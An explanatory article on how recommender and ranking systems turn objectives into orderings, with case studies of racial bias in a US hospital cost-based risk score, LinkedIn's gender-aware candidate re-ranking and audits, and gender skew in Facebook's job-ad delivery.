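# How Competing Objectives in Recommender and Ranking Systems Lead to Discrimination, Filter Bubbles and Viral Spread

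## How ranking systems turn an objective into an order

A ranking system is software that scores each item in a set and orders the items by score. The items may be posts, advertisements, products, songs, job candidates or patients. A recommender system is a ranking system that orders items for a particular user, usually without a search query. Examples include Facebook's feed, YouTube's column of suggested videos and Netflix's rows of films. According to the computer scientist Narayanan in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Amazon launched the first widely known online recommender system in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s.

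Every ranking system has an objective, a quantity its builders have set it to maximize, such as predicted clicks or revenue. Other people also have a stake in the order it produces. A job applicant wants fair consideration, a reader wants something worth reading, and the public has an interest in accurate news. Maximizing one quantity may serve these interests well or badly, and often nobody has checked which. Critics accuse ranking systems of discriminating against some groups, narrowing what people see, and rapidly spreading false or divisive material. To judge these criticisms, one needs to know how a system turns its objective into an order.

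### From billions of items to one screen

A large platform may hold billions of items and has to fill a screen quickly, so engineers split the work into stages. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design. Moderators and automated filters first remove whatever breaks the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough procedure picks out candidates, typically a few hundred to a few thousand. A slower model scores each candidate, and the system sorts them by score. Many systems then re-rank the results by a second rule, for instance so that a single topic does not fill the screen. *TGR* (2026), a paper by engineers at Tencent, lists the industry's stages as retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and reranking, which adds a rough sort between picking the candidates and scoring them.

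X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so outsiders can follow its stages. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found that the 2025 version gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers. To find posts by strangers, the May 2026 version uses one neural network to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and another to turn each post into a list of the same kind, according to its documentation (X, 2026). The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The posts with the largest totals become candidates.

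The ranking model then estimates how likely the user is to like each candidate, reply to it, share it, watch it to the end or hide it. It bases these estimates on what similar people did with similar items. Narayanan lists three kinds of evidence that two people are similar: whom they follow and interact with, what they have done on the platform before, and demographics such as age, language and location. Past behaviour soon outweighs the rest because there is so much of it. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Even so, the individual predictions are poor. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions are useful in aggregate because small differences in probability add up over millions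 of users.

Some newer systems merge these stages. A generative recommender produces the code of the user's next item directly, as a language model produces the next word. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies mostly use such models for the candidate stage and pass a hundred to more than a thousand items on to a separate ranker. A few systems, including OneRec at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, can replace all the stages.

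### The additive score

A list of probabilities is not yet an order. One post may be likely to draw a like and unlikely to draw a reply, and another the reverse. The common solution is an additive score, which multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and sums the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ might be the probability that the user likes the post and p₂ the probability that they reply, while w₁ and w₂ are numbers the company chooses. Suppose the user has a 0.10 probability of liking post A and a 0.01 probability of replying to it. For post B, these probabilities are 0.04 and 0.03. The user also has a 0.002 probability of reporting post B as abusive and no chance of reporting post A.

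| Weights | Post A | Post B | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1, reply 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 | A |
| Like 1, reply 10 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 | B |
| Like 1, reply 10, report −100 | 0.20 − 0 = 0.20 | 0.34 − 0.20 = 0.14 | A |

Only the weights differ between rows; the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. With no weight on reports, the two posts tie at 0.13 when the reply weight is 3, and B ranks first at any higher reply weight. Doubling every weight would double every score without changing the order, so the order depends on the ratios between the weights. The weights apply to probabilities, not counts. People reply to posts much less often than they like them, so a reply weight has to be fairly large before replies affect the order, and a large weight on a rare action does not by itself show that the designers value that action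 highly.

Real systems also use negative weights like the one in the last row. X puts them on blocks, mutes and reports to push down posts that the user would probably dislike. Outsiders can rarely see the actual values. Bekavac and Mayer found that all 30 weights in the 2025 code were set to zero, because X had kept the working numbers out of the release. Companies also change their weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, so a published set may soon be out of date.

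After computing the sum, the ranking system adjusts the scores further. The default settings of X's 2025 code multiply a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow its author, and by 0.75 again if it is a reply, so a reply from an unfollowed account keeps 0.5625 of its original score. Re-ranking also matters because the additive score treats each post separately. Ten good posts on one subject can all score highly, and the formula does not lower any post's score for repeating the subject of the others.

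### What systems rank for, and how objectives compete

Most social media systems rank posts for engagement. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that occurs during normal use of a platform and is thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. It includes clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. A company's real goals may be advertising revenue or satisfied users who return next month, but as Narayanan points out, the system can't use those goals to choose which post to show one person at one moment. It can use engagement because it can measure the user's response after each post.

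The score can also include the owner's profit directly, a practice that Stray and colleagues describe as most developed in online shopping. A shop might multiply the probability of a purchase by the profit on the sale. A kettle that 5% of shoppers would buy, at a $2 profit, scores 0.10. One that 3% would buy, at a $5 profit, scores 0.15 and ranks first, even though fewer shoppers would buy it.

Technical convenience is easier to overlook because it isn't written into a formula. Narayanan estimates that comparing every user with every post would be millions of times slower than using an optimised method, which is why the candidate stage is rough. A post missed at that stage gets no score, however well it would have suited the user. Running costs also influence the choice of design. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports that OneRec's are 10.6% of the staged pipeline's. Convenience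 also shapes what a system predicts, because clicks and bills are already in the database, while satisfaction and health mostly are not.

Two objectives can compete inside the score, where the weights determine how much of one the company gives up for the other. Replies and reports compete this way in the table above. Teams sometimes add a guardrail, which limits how far a second quantity, such as the diversity of sources, may fall when they change the system. An objective can also be missing from the score, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. The system will then give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in what the score does contain. For example, the scores in the table would not change if post A were true and post B false. Unlike a badly chosen weight, an omission leaves no number for anyone to defend, and it may be discovered only when an outsider measures what the company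 did not.

### Proxies and preferences

Almost everything in a score is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what matters. For example, medical cost can stand in for medical need, and clicks can stand in for interest. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012. Video makers responded by using lurid thumbnails to attract clicks, and YouTube switched to expected watch time, which is also a proxy, but a better one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses some of its meaning once people act on it, as when teachers teach to the test.

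A proxy can also be less accurate for some people than for others. Stray and colleagues give the example of dwell time, the time a person spends on an item. If older users read more slowly, a system that treats dwell time as a measure of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are. The measurement creates this difference between age groups without anyone intending it.

Most feeds rely mainly on behaviour as a proxy for preference. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, distinguish stated preferences, which are what users say they want and value, from revealed preferences, which are what their behaviour suggests they want. Someone may open every post about a celebrity's divorce yet say, when asked, that they want to see fewer of them. One common explanation for this gap draws on psychology's distinction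 between fast, automatic responses and slower, reflective judgement. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that the fast responses are more frequent and easier to predict, so a system that learns from behaviour favours them even when users would, on reflection, choose otherwise.

A survey answer that conflicts with a click is not necessarily the user's true preference, because people give answers that make them look good and the wording of a question can change the result. Surveys also reach very few users, so companies have begun to train models that predict how a user would answer a survey question about a given item, and to rank items partly by those predictions. This brings stated preferences into the score but adds another proxy.

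### The feedback loop

The model learns from what users do after they see the ranked list, so the current order affects later predictions. Lerman depicts this as a circle: behaviour becomes data, the data train the algorithm, the algorithm governs exposure, and exposure influences behaviour.

In the earlier example of posts A and B, a reply weight of 10 and no weight on reports puts B at the top. More people see it there, partly because of position bias, the tendency to pay more attention to whatever comes first. Some of them reply, and their replies become evidence that people reply to posts like B. Post A, lower down, collects less evidence of any kind. A small early difference can therefore grow without either post changing. Engineers try to correct for position, but they have to work out how much of the response is due to the post and how much to its place on the screen.

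The record also doesn't show what else a user might have chosen. Chen and colleagues describe a common method for training generative recommenders in which the log holds one next item for each user and training treats every other candidate as wrong. Many of those candidates are items the user could plausibly have chosen.

### Discrimination, filter bubbles and polarisation

Discrimination means treating people worse, or producing worse outcomes for them, because of a characteristic such as race, sex or age. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which the decision-maker uses the characteristic itself, from disparate impact, in which a rule that does not mention the group still leaves it worse off. An employer can defend a rule that has a disparate impact by showing a business need for it. A ranking system can disadvantage some of its users by serving them less well, or some of the people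 it ranks by placing them lower.

Leaving a characteristic such as race out of the data offers little protection against discrimination. Some years ago, Black users of Netflix complained that the service was showing them film thumbnails with minor Black characters. Netflix replied that it did not ask users for their race. Narayanan explains that both could be right, because viewing habits differ somewhat between groups, and a model that looks for patterns in viewing can reconstruct something close to race without being told to. Judging whether a result is unfair requires comparing people who are alike in the respect that matters, such as equally ill patients or equally qualified applicants, because an unequal result alone does not prove unfairness.

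A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees that is caused by personalised ranking. An echo chamber, as the term is used here, is a narrowing that people cause themselves by choosing whom to follow and what to read. People often use the two terms interchangeably, and Stray and colleagues complain that writers have applied both to a wide variety of phenomena. If a user follows only conservative accounts, a plain list of their latest posts will be one-sided even without personalised ranking. To find a filter bubble, a researcher has to show that the ranked feed is narrower than the user's own choices would have made it.

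Narrow information is one of several suspected causes of polarisation, a term with two common meanings. Issue polarisation is a growing distance between people's positions on policy. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people regard their own political side and how warmly they regard the other. Someone who rates their own party 80 and the opposing party 20 on a warmth scale from 0 to 100 has a gap of 60. The two kinds of polarisation need not change together. People can come to detest their opponents without disagreeing with them more than before, so a study that finds no change in policy opinions has not ruled out a change in hostility.

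### Viral spread and the baseline problem

Posts on social media spread through sharing as well as ranking. The chain of shares that starts from one post is called a cascade. A viral post spreads from person to person, whereas a president's post may be popular without being viral because it reaches millions directly from one account. Researchers measure this difference by structural virality, the average number of steps between any two people in the cascade. On most platforms, ranking affects who sees a post and therefore who can share it.

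Critics often say that an algorithm "amplifies" certain material. In *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) ask what baseline this is measured against. Suppose that 300 people in a group of 10,000 see a post in a ranked feed. If 200 would have seen it in a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, the ranking has amplified the post by a factor of 1.5. If 400 would have seen it under last year's version of the ranking, the new version has cut its audience to 0.75 of what it would have been. Both can be true of the same post, so a claim of amplification needs a baseline. Without one, "amplified" means no more than "shown", since whatever a feed shows takes the place of something else.

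No baseline for measuring amplification is neutral. The chronological feed is the usual choice and is reasonable for Twitter, which began with one, but it favours accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. For Spotify or YouTube, a chronological list of every new upload would be close to useless. Another option is to compare a type of post's share of what people see with its share of everything available. But Stray and colleagues point out that someone who floods the platform with copies of a message increases the amount available, and so can lower its measured amplification even while more people see it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* discusses both the lack of an agreed baseline and disagreement about which parts of a platform belong to "the algorithm".

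*Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) proposes a stricter term, relative algorithmic amplification, defined as the change in an item's distribution under one algorithm compared with another, with user behaviour held constant. Holding behaviour constant is hard. If a party's posts reach more people under a new ranking, the ranking may favour them, or the party's supporters may click more. Randomly assigning users to one ranking or the other helps, but people in the two groups still talk to each other, and publishers change what they write once they learn what does well. In some experiments users took three to six months to adapt, so a measurement over a few weeks can give a different result from one over a year, even with the same posts and baseline.

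## Ranking people: hospital patients and job candidates

Two well-studied systems that rank people can be used to test the common assumption that making a ranking fairer must make it less accurate. They also show two ways a ranking can discriminate. US hospitals chose patients for extra care with a score that predicted the wrong thing, the cost of treatment. In LinkedIn's search for job candidates, even accurate scores could lead to discrimination, because an ordered list can turn tiny differences in score into large differences in attention.

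### A health score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care-management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. The programmes pay for dedicated nurses and extra appointments, so places are scarce, and hospitals use commercial software to decide who needs them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a study of one of the most widely used products, which GovTech identified as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro.

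The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the total cost of their care in the next. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

Cost is a plausible proxy for need because sicker people generally use more care, but a bill records only the care a patient received. A woman with diabetes who can't get time off work for an appointment generates no bill, so in the claims data she looks healthier than an equally ill patient who went. Everyone in the study had insurance, yet care for Black patients still cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Among patients with the same specific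 illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several likely causes, including transport, childcare, discrimination by doctors and long-standing distrust of the health system. They cite a randomized trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when assigned to a Black doctor than to a white one. Their own data can't separate these causes, but the effect on the score is the same whichever matters most.

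### Comparing patients with equal scores

The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The Black patients were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2 for white patients. Comparing only average scores and costs would have suggested that Black patients were doing fine, since they had slightly higher scores (the 52nd percentile against the 50th) and higher costs ($8,442 against $7,540).

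Obermeyer and colleagues therefore compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. In effect, a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same rank.

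When the researchers compared costs instead of health, the gap almost disappeared. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The software predicted costs, as it was built to do, about equally well for both groups. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 paper on the choice of measurements in medical research, points out that the model would therefore have passed conventional validation. Checking predicted costs against actual costs would not have revealed the fault.

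### What happened when the target changed

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this by simulation, replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses patients actually had, which could not have been known a year in advance, so better software would not necessarily reach 46.5%.

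A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers used the hospital's own data to build three models that differed only in what they were trained to predict, then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
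| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Avoidable costs here are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. Changing the target from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The model became worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, so it was both fairer and more accurate for a programme meant to help the sickest patients.

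Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes work chiefly by preventing emergencies, and that they increase spending on things like primary care. On avoidable costs, the illness model did almost as well as the total-cost model (18.2% against 18.7%), which may answer objections from hospitals that mainly want to save money.

In most cases the score was meant only to prompt doctors, so they could in principle have corrected it, but they did so slightly at most. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

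### The vendor's response and later checks

The vendor repeated the analysis on its national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. The vendor and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The 2019 paper describes the change as a first step towards a future version of the product, not one that hospitals were already using.

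New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, telling it to show that the software was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed that its model was "highly predictive of cost", which was true but did not answer the criticism. It also described the score as "just one of many data elements", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. This second defence is better, though the enrolment figures suggest that the other elements made little difference.

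New York has since issued guidance on insurers' use of AI. According to Willkie's *What's in NYDFS guidance on use of AI in insurance* (2024), a law firm's summary, the guidance covers underwriting and pricing, so it does not address scores used to decide who gets a nurse. Actuaries were also still working on the general problem of algorithmic bias. In *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias* (2025), a committee of the American Academy of Actuaries was exploring how to assess the effects of such bias.

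*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for catching a bad target before anyone uses the model. Its developers tested it on the same health-cost problem, using 1,024 patient records, or 3% of the available data. They labelled the records with total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness in turn, and found that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased target. The method needs alternative targets to compare, so a company that has only bills can't use it to discover that bills are a poor measure of illness.

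The model's inputs need the same scrutiny, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines them using the Obermeyer case. Suppose that people who live far from a clinic visit it less often but are just as ill. Adding distance to the model would improve its predictions of cost but push those patients further down a list that is supposed to reflect need.

### How rank exaggerates small differences

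A better target would not by itself make a ranking of job candidates fair, because of position bias: recruiters start at the top and may never reach the later pages. Researchers often approximate this with a formula in which attention at a given rank is 1/log₂(rank + 1):

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

In a hypothetical pool of six job applicants, three belong to group A and score 0.80, and three belong to group B and score 0.79. Sorting by score puts group A in places 1 to 3, which receive 2.13 units of attention in total, and group B in places 4 to 6, which receive 1.17. Group A therefore gets about 1.8 times as much attention as group B for a score about 1% higher. Real attention may fall faster or slower than the formula implies, and a company can measure it by experiment, but any steep decline exaggerates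 small score differences in the same way.

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use a similar example with three men and three women, in which the men's average score is 0.03 higher. They put the women's loss of exposure at 30%, although their formula gives 45%. They also point out that the difference in scores could arise because just 3% of employers are biased against women. The ranking would then put women at a large disadvantage with every employer because of the prejudice of a few.

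Their remedy treats exposure as something the ranking hands out, and asks for a fair division of it. An applicant's exposure is the attention at each place multiplied by the probability of appearing there:

Exposure of applicant i = Pᵢ₁v₁ + Pᵢ₂v₂ + … + PᵢₙVₙ

Here Pᵢ₁ is the probability that the system puts applicant i first, v₁ is the attention that first place receives, and so on down the list. The system uses probabilities because two people can't share first place in a single list, but different recruiters can see different orders. A standard optimisation method finds the most useful set of probabilities that meets a chosen fairness rule. The system then breaks the probabilities down into a mixture of ordinary lists and shows each recruiter one of them.

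Singh and Joachims offer three rules. Demographic parity requires equal average exposure for both groups, whatever their scores. The rule they call disparate treatment requires each group's average exposure to be proportional to its average score. The rule they call disparate impact requires each group's average expected clicks to be proportional to its average score. The last two names come from discrimination law, but here they refer only to these formulas.

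For the six applicants above, exposure proportional to score would mean showing group A first to 51% of recruiters and group B first to the other 49%. A standard measure of a list's usefulness is the sum of each applicant's score multiplied by the attention they receive. This total would fall by only 0.2%. In their own example, Singh and Joachims found a loss of 0.4% from demographic parity.

The loss is small because the scores are close. If group B scored 0.02 instead of 0.79, equal exposure would cut the usefulness of the list by 22%, since half of recruiters' attention would go to people they had no use for. Proportional exposure avoids most of that loss because it gives a group with very low scores very little attention. But both rules use the scores without correcting them. If the scores understate one group, as the hospital score did, dividing exposure in proportion to them will preserve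 the error.

### LinkedIn's representative re-ranking

LinkedIn took a simpler approach. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), who worked there at the time, describe it in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. Recruiters use LinkedIn's Talent Search tool to look for candidates by criteria such as skills, job title and location. The software finds every member who matches, then a model scores each one by the likelihood of a successful hire. Before 2018, recruiters saw the candidates in order of that score.

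The re-ranking adds a step at the end. It takes the share of women and men among everyone who matched the search and keeps the list close to those shares from top to bottom. For each place in turn, the procedure is:

1. Multiply each gender's share by the number of the place and round down. This is the minimum number of candidates of that gender who should have appeared by then. Rounding up gives the maximum.
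2. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, choose its highest-scoring remaining candidate.
3. Otherwise, choose the highest-scoring remaining candidate of any gender that has not reached its maximum.

Suppose women make up 40% of the matching candidates. The best men score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, and the best women score 0.80 and 0.78.

| Place | Minimum women so far | Minimum men so far | Candidate chosen |
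|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Man, 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Man, 0.88 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Woman, 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | Man, 0.86 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | Woman, 0.78 |

The first five places now have the right proportions of men and women, but not equal exposure. By the attention formula above, the average man gets about 1.55 times as much attention as the average woman, because men hold the first two places. If women were only 20% of the matching candidates, the rule would not require a woman until fifth place. Counting candidates from each group is easier to explain to recruiters than dividing exposure, but it corrects less of the imbalance.

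The choice of target shares matters more than the procedure. LinkedIn used the gender shares among everyone who met the recruiter's criteria. Geyik and colleagues link this choice to equal opportunity, which means that gender should not affect a qualified person's chance of appearing near the top. Using the shares among all members would give demographic parity. With LinkedIn's choice, the re-ranking can't correct for gender gaps that the criteria create. If a recruiter asks for ten years without a career break, and fewer women than men meet that condition, the target share of women will be lower too.

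In 2018, LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of users of its recruiting product, showing re-ranked results to a randomly chosen half. The proportion of searches that met the minimum for both genders at every place in the ranking rose from 33% to 95%. In the first 100 places, the less well-represented gender's share rose from roughly 77% of its target to about 99%. The number of messages that recruiters sent and the number that candidates accepted each changed by no more than about 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then introduced the re-ranking for all users of the product.

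This is good evidence that the fairness rule did not noticeably hurt LinkedIn's business, but weaker evidence about how it affected the people ranked, because the published results don't break the messages down by gender and don't cover hiring. The result also seems better than theory would predict. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, reports that correcting a model during training usually reduces accuracy less than re-ranking afterwards. Geyik and colleagues preferred re-ranking because it works with any model and can come after other filters, such as one that removes people who already work for the recruiter's company.

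The method also has to use gender, whereas the hospital software disadvantaged Black patients without using race. Choosing a lower-scoring candidate because of gender looks much like the disparate treatment that US law forbids. How hiring law applies to ranking software is unsettled, and one lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns this area. Extending the method to race would be harder because only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race.

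### An outside test of Talent Search

In 2023, *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* said that the company would explore audits by outside experts it had vetted. Behzad, Devic and colleagues audited LinkedIn's candidate search without an invitation in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2026). Researchers had already found skewed delivery of job ads on Facebook, but the team knew of no independent study of LinkedIn's candidate search. They ran 78 searches from New York in early 2025, collected about 26,000 candidates, and inferred gender mostly from first names. Two team members checked 5,700 profiles by hand and agreed with the automatic labels 95% of the time.

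In nearly every search for a specific position, women made up a smaller share of the first 25 places than of all the candidates returned. The gap had mostly disappeared by about place 75 to 100. In 12 searches with almost complete results, which the researchers examined closely, the imbalance throughout the first 100 places was significantly larger than LinkedIn had reported in 2019. Some imbalance is unavoidable near the top, because three places cannot be exactly 40% women, but a gap remained after the researchers allowed for this.

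Women were also more likely to disappear from the top of the list when the researchers repeated a search over the following days. In both the first 25 and the first 50 places, turnover was about seven percentage points higher for women than for men. The researchers could not tell whether these candidates had found jobs or moved down the list.

Behzad and colleagues take the shrinking gap as a sign that LinkedIn still re-ranks by gender, but this inference is shaky because most of the searches with the fullest data returned fewer than 200 people. If a search returns 150 people, the first 100 will resemble the full list however they are ranked. The audit also used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper product that shows only people within three steps of the user's network, so it may have missed candidates who would have improved the gender balance for a large employer. The gap near the top is harder to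 dismiss because recruiters look there first.

### Complaints about LinkedIn's feed

In late 2025, women began to complain about a separate LinkedIn system, the feed that ranks members' posts. According to *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?* (Davis, 2025), some heavy users had been reporting lower engagement for months. Under the hashtag #WearthePants, women changed the gender on their profiles to test whether their posts would reach more people.

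The Independent traces the trend to two entrepreneurs, Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, who published a post and asked two men to publish the same one at the same time. The men's posts reached more people, although the women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400. Megan Cornish, a communications strategist, reported 399% more views after changing her gender setting to male, though she made other changes at the same time. After a woman reporting for AFP changed her setting, her posts gained thousands more impressions than in the previous week.

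LinkedIn denied that gender was involved. Sakshi Jain, the company's head of responsible AI, said in a public response quoted by Social Media Today that the feed does not use age, race or gender to decide how visible a post is. She also said LinkedIn had tested several of the posts in question and found that gender had not influenced their distribution. The company said it also checks whether its systems rank one group systematically lower than another. Jain's statement included no figures from these tests.

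The women's experiments can't establish bias. Post reach varies greatly from week to week, and someone whose views rise by 399% is more likely to announce it than someone whose views stay the same. The test by Gallop and Evans is better because the text and timing were identical, but it compared only four accounts, which differed in many ways besides gender.

LinkedIn's denial doesn't settle the matter either, because the hospital software didn't use race and still ranked Black patients below equally sick white ones. A feed could disadvantage women if members respond more readily to men's posts and the model learns from those responses. It could also favour a style of writing that is more common among men. Carol Kulik, a management researcher interviewed by The Washington Post, believed that LinkedIn did not intend to suppress any group, but thought the feed would of course be sensitive to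 gendered language.

These explanations predict different results. If the gender setting itself matters, changing it alone should change a post's reach. If the cause is writing style, rewriting the post should change its reach, but changing the setting should not. If the cause is other members' prejudice, changing the name and photograph should have the largest effect. A proper test would make these changes separately, at random, across many accounts. Campaigners have petitioned for an independent audit (*Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn*). The feed has since changed, and any new test would have to take the current version into account. In November 2026, *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that LinkedIn now uses numerical summaries produced by a language model to recommend posts from people whom a member does not follow.

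## Facebook's delivery of job and housing ads

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, such as adults in North Carolina, and sets a budget. Facebook's software then decides which members of that audience see the ad. Advertisers could once discriminate openly when choosing the audience, for instance by keeping a housing ad from people with certain "ethnic affinities". In 2019 Facebook settled several lawsuits by removing age, gender and postcode from the targeting options for housing, job and credit ads. The change did not affect how the software picks viewers from the audience. An employer can choose an audience of both men and women and still reach mostly men. Researchers call this delivery skew, meaning that the people shown an ad differ in make-up from the audience it could have reached.

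### How an auction can exclude a group

Whenever a user reaches a space for an ad, the software holds an auction among the ads whose audiences include that user. The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for each ad's score:

Total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

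The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Most advertisers set only a budget and let Meta, Facebook's parent company, bid for them, so Meta's models supply all three quantities.

Suppose an employer bids $10 for a click on a job ad, and ad quality is zero. The model predicts a 2% chance that a man will click and a 1% chance that a woman will, so the ad is worth $0.20 for a man and $0.10 for a woman. Against a rival ad worth $0.15 for everyone, the job ad would be shown to every man and no women. Predicted rates of 1.6% and 1.4% would have the same effect. Real skew is usually less extreme, because predictions vary from person to person and rival ads change from one auction to the next.

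Women can miss the job ad even when they are as likely as men to click on it. If the job ad is worth 0.20 for everyone, but a shop's ad is worth 0.25 for women and 0.15 for men, the job ad again reaches only men. Neither the employer nor the shop tried to keep women from seeing job ads.

*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) names three main causes of delivery skew: predicted relevance, competition for costly audiences, and differences in base rates, meaning how often each group actually responds. Predictions and base rates are easily confused. A model may underestimate women's interest because of a stereotype in its training data, in which case correcting it would help the employer too. But if women do click less often, showing the ad equally to both sexes will reduce the employer's clicks even if every prediction is perfect.

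### Women cost more to reach

The best-known evidence on competition comes from an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Lambrecht and Tucker ran the ad on Facebook in 191 countries for *Algorithmic Bias?* (2018), targeting both men and women over 18. Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women. The gap was widest at ages 35 to 44, where men saw the ad 412,457 times and women saw it 283,596 times.

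Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% against 0.131%), so a lack of interest among women seemed an unlikely explanation for the gap. The gap was also unrelated to World Bank figures on women's education, employment and general inequality in each country. Prices fitted the gap better, since separate data showed that advertisers paid more to reach women, especially in the age group where the STEM ad was least successful at reaching them. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that women are valuable to advertisers because they make more household purchases. Records from an online retailer also showed that women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to buy. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker says the same economics would apply to ads for housing, insurance or shoes.

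The click rates are weaker evidence than they look, because if women are expensive to reach, a cheap ad will win auctions only for the women with the highest predicted click rates, which raises the average click rate among those who see it. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of price more directly by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience went from over 55% men with the smallest budgets to under 45% with the largest. The ad and the target audience stayed the same, so the budget must have caused the change.

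Lambrecht and Tucker conclude that regulators may not detect this kind of skew by making platforms publish their code. An inspector reading the code would probably have found only a program for keeping advertisers' costs down, because the skew came from what shops were willing to pay for ads.

### Predictions from a picture

Ali and colleagues also tested the effect of predicted relevance by varying the ads while keeping the budget and target audience the same. An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% men, and one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% women. Most of this difference came from the picture. When the ads had only a web link and a blank image, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% men and the cosmetics ad's was 40% men. When the researchers swapped the pictures six and a half hours into a run, the audiences switched within an hour, although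 men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

To find out whether Facebook was reacting to users or predicting their reactions, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the image file still contained the picture. Among all US users, the audience was about 60% men for ads with hidden "masculine" pictures and about 45% men for ads with hidden "feminine" ones, much like the audiences for the same ads with visible pictures. Because users couldn't see the hidden pictures, their responses could not have caused this difference, and software must have classified the images and predicted who would want them.

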